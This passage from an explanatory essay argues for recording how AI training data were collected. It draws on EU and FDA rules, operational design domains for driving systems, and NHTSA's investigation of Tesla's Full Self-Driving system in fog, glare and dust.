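Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" data; the standard depends on the system's intended purpose. If it applied to the land-cover model, the company could meet it by collecting winter images or by stating that the model is for summer use only, provided that customers keep to that limit. Article 10 mostly doesn't apply to cars, because the EU approves them under separate rules.

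The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its expectations for AI medical devices mainly in guidance that is not legally binding. In 2021, it published ten principles with the Canadian and British regulators. Under these principles, data should represent the intended patients, test data should be independent of the training data, and developers should consider whether the two sets share patients, equipment or sites. In more detailed draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that developers describe how they collected both sets and report performance for relevant subgroups.

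Such a description would help with a case like the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues only if it gave the share of X-rays labeled positive at each site. A list of hospitals and scanners would make the data look varied without showing that pneumonia labels were far more common at one hospital than at the other.

### The conditions a driving system is designed for

In driving automation, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. SAE International, an engineering association, provides the standard definition, which covers the environment, the place, the time of day and features of the road or traffic. A small robotaxi service might be limited to certain streets, in daylight, without heavy rain. In September 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for the geographic and time-of-day restrictions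 on its Cybercab robotaxi, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026).

The operational design domain is the manufacturer's statement of the target conditions, so engineers can compare it with the record of the training data. They need to compare combinations as well as single conditions. If 20% of the footage was recorded at night and 10% in fog, both conditions may seem well covered even if the footage includes no foggy nights. Three kinds of lighting, four of weather and five of road make 60 combinations to check.

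A system can also leave its operational design domain during a journey, for instance when a car drives into fog, and a person or a machine then has to detect this. In a driver-assistance system the driver must supervise throughout, but a driver who trusts the system may not realise that the cameras can no longer detect the road.

### The investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system

NHTSA is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage, which began in October 2024 after four crash reports. The agency identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the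 crash. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002).

NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects reduced visibility and warns the driver in time. It has made no finding about the training data, and the crashes do not show that a lack of foggy or dusty footage caused them. Too little such footage could explain the crashes, but so could a warning threshold that was too high. The cameras may also have captured too little information, since Tesla stopped using radar for this task in a transition that began in 2021.

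NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for evidence that could help separate them. One request is for the system's maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects, and its accuracy in measuring relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has no such figures, it must provide comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions.

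In another request, NHTSA asks about two versions of the software that detects poor visibility. It asks how large the training, validation and test sets were, how many examples in them show fog, glare or airborne dust, and when Tesla enlarged or changed them. It also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the software. A record of how data were collected should include this kind of information.

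In the letter, NHTSA also asks how often this software was right and wrong, but does not ask for separate counts for fog, glare and dust. An overall count could hide a complete failure in dust if dust is rare in the test set. NHTSA would learn more by asking for the errors under each condition.

The investigation covers only reduced visibility, which NHTSA defines as something the vehicle cannot clear. The agency notes that headlights may deal with darkness and wipers with ordinary rain. The investigation therefore does not assess FSD on a normal night, a condition in which the detectors in the BDD100K experiments lost accuracy.

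NHTSA also asks Tesla whether several of its public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla says that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. A fleet that size must drive through a lot of fog, but the footage becomes training data only if Tesla keeps it and labels it correctly. So the number of fog examples in the training set is better evidence of how well FSD handles fog than the mileage is.

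Tesla has changed the system since some of the crashes. In June 2024 it began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 it announced a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA wants to know whether this would have helped in each crash, and whether Tesla then adjusted the thresholds of its visibility software. The adjustment matters because thresholds chosen for the old images may not suit the new ones.

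Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, but not for those about the datasets or about performance in fog, smoke and glare. According to the document that opened the engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2026), the investigation also covers six more recent incidents that may be related. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and listed no recall resulting from it.

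### Objections to relying on records

Documenting a dataset thoroughly takes work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that a full datasheet has more than fifty questions. It provides full datasheets for three popular datasets and introduces a shorter form for the rest, because the full one needed too much effort.

But much of the work of documenting data collection comes from reconstructing the facts later. A camera or satellite can record the date, position and settings automatically, and a few lines of code can then tabulate these conditions against the labels. Effort also doesn't explain why so many papers leave out the collection period, which takes one line to state. A short form listing the dates, sites, instruments, rule for discarding data and source of labels would cover most of what the land-cover example needed.

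It may be impossible to complete the record for pictures from the web, but a developer can still draw 400 of them at random and note the lighting, weather and viewpoint in each by eye. At a minute per picture, this takes less than seven hours and is enough to estimate the share of night pictures to within five percentage points. The developer cannot learn from this sample what rule was used to discard pictures or why someone took each one.

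An incomplete record can mislead if the gaps are not random. People may be more likely to leave out a condition that would make the dataset look bad, or may never have noticed it. Similarly, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes are therefore not a reliable count of how often the problem occurs. It is safest to treat a blank field as an untested condition, not as evidence that the system fails or works well under that condition.

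Companies also keep records secret to protect trade secrets or patients' privacy. In August 2025, during the first stage of the Tesla investigation, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version was available. The regulator could still read the response, but independent researchers could not check it.

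An organization can keep its data secret and still publish some descriptions of them. A company could publish the number of training examples by weather, hour and type of road without releasing any driving footage. Drivers would learn from those numbers whether the company had any evidence for a claim that its car can handle fog, though competitors might learn a little too. Hospitals publishing similar counts would have to combine very small groups so that nobody could identify a patient.

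A more serious objection is that performance tests could make records unnecessary. If the ministry tested the land-cover model on 1,000 images chosen at random from those it intends to map, and checked each result with a field visit, it would know the model's accuracy to within about two percentage points without knowing anything about the training data. If a good test contradicts what a record suggests, the test should prevail. A model that does well on a large, random sample of winter images works in winter, even if it was trained only on summer images.

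A random sample contains few examples of rare conditions, so testers who want more have to decide which conditions to look for. A record of how the training data were collected helps them choose. After a failure, developers can also use the record to check whether the training data lacked the conditions in which the system failed, before they pay for a new sensor.

The record of how training data were collected also affects how to interpret a good score. If a pneumonia network does well on one hospital's films, readers can tell only from that record whether its training films were collected under the same conditions. A good score under conditions absent from training is much better evidence that the network will work elsewhere.
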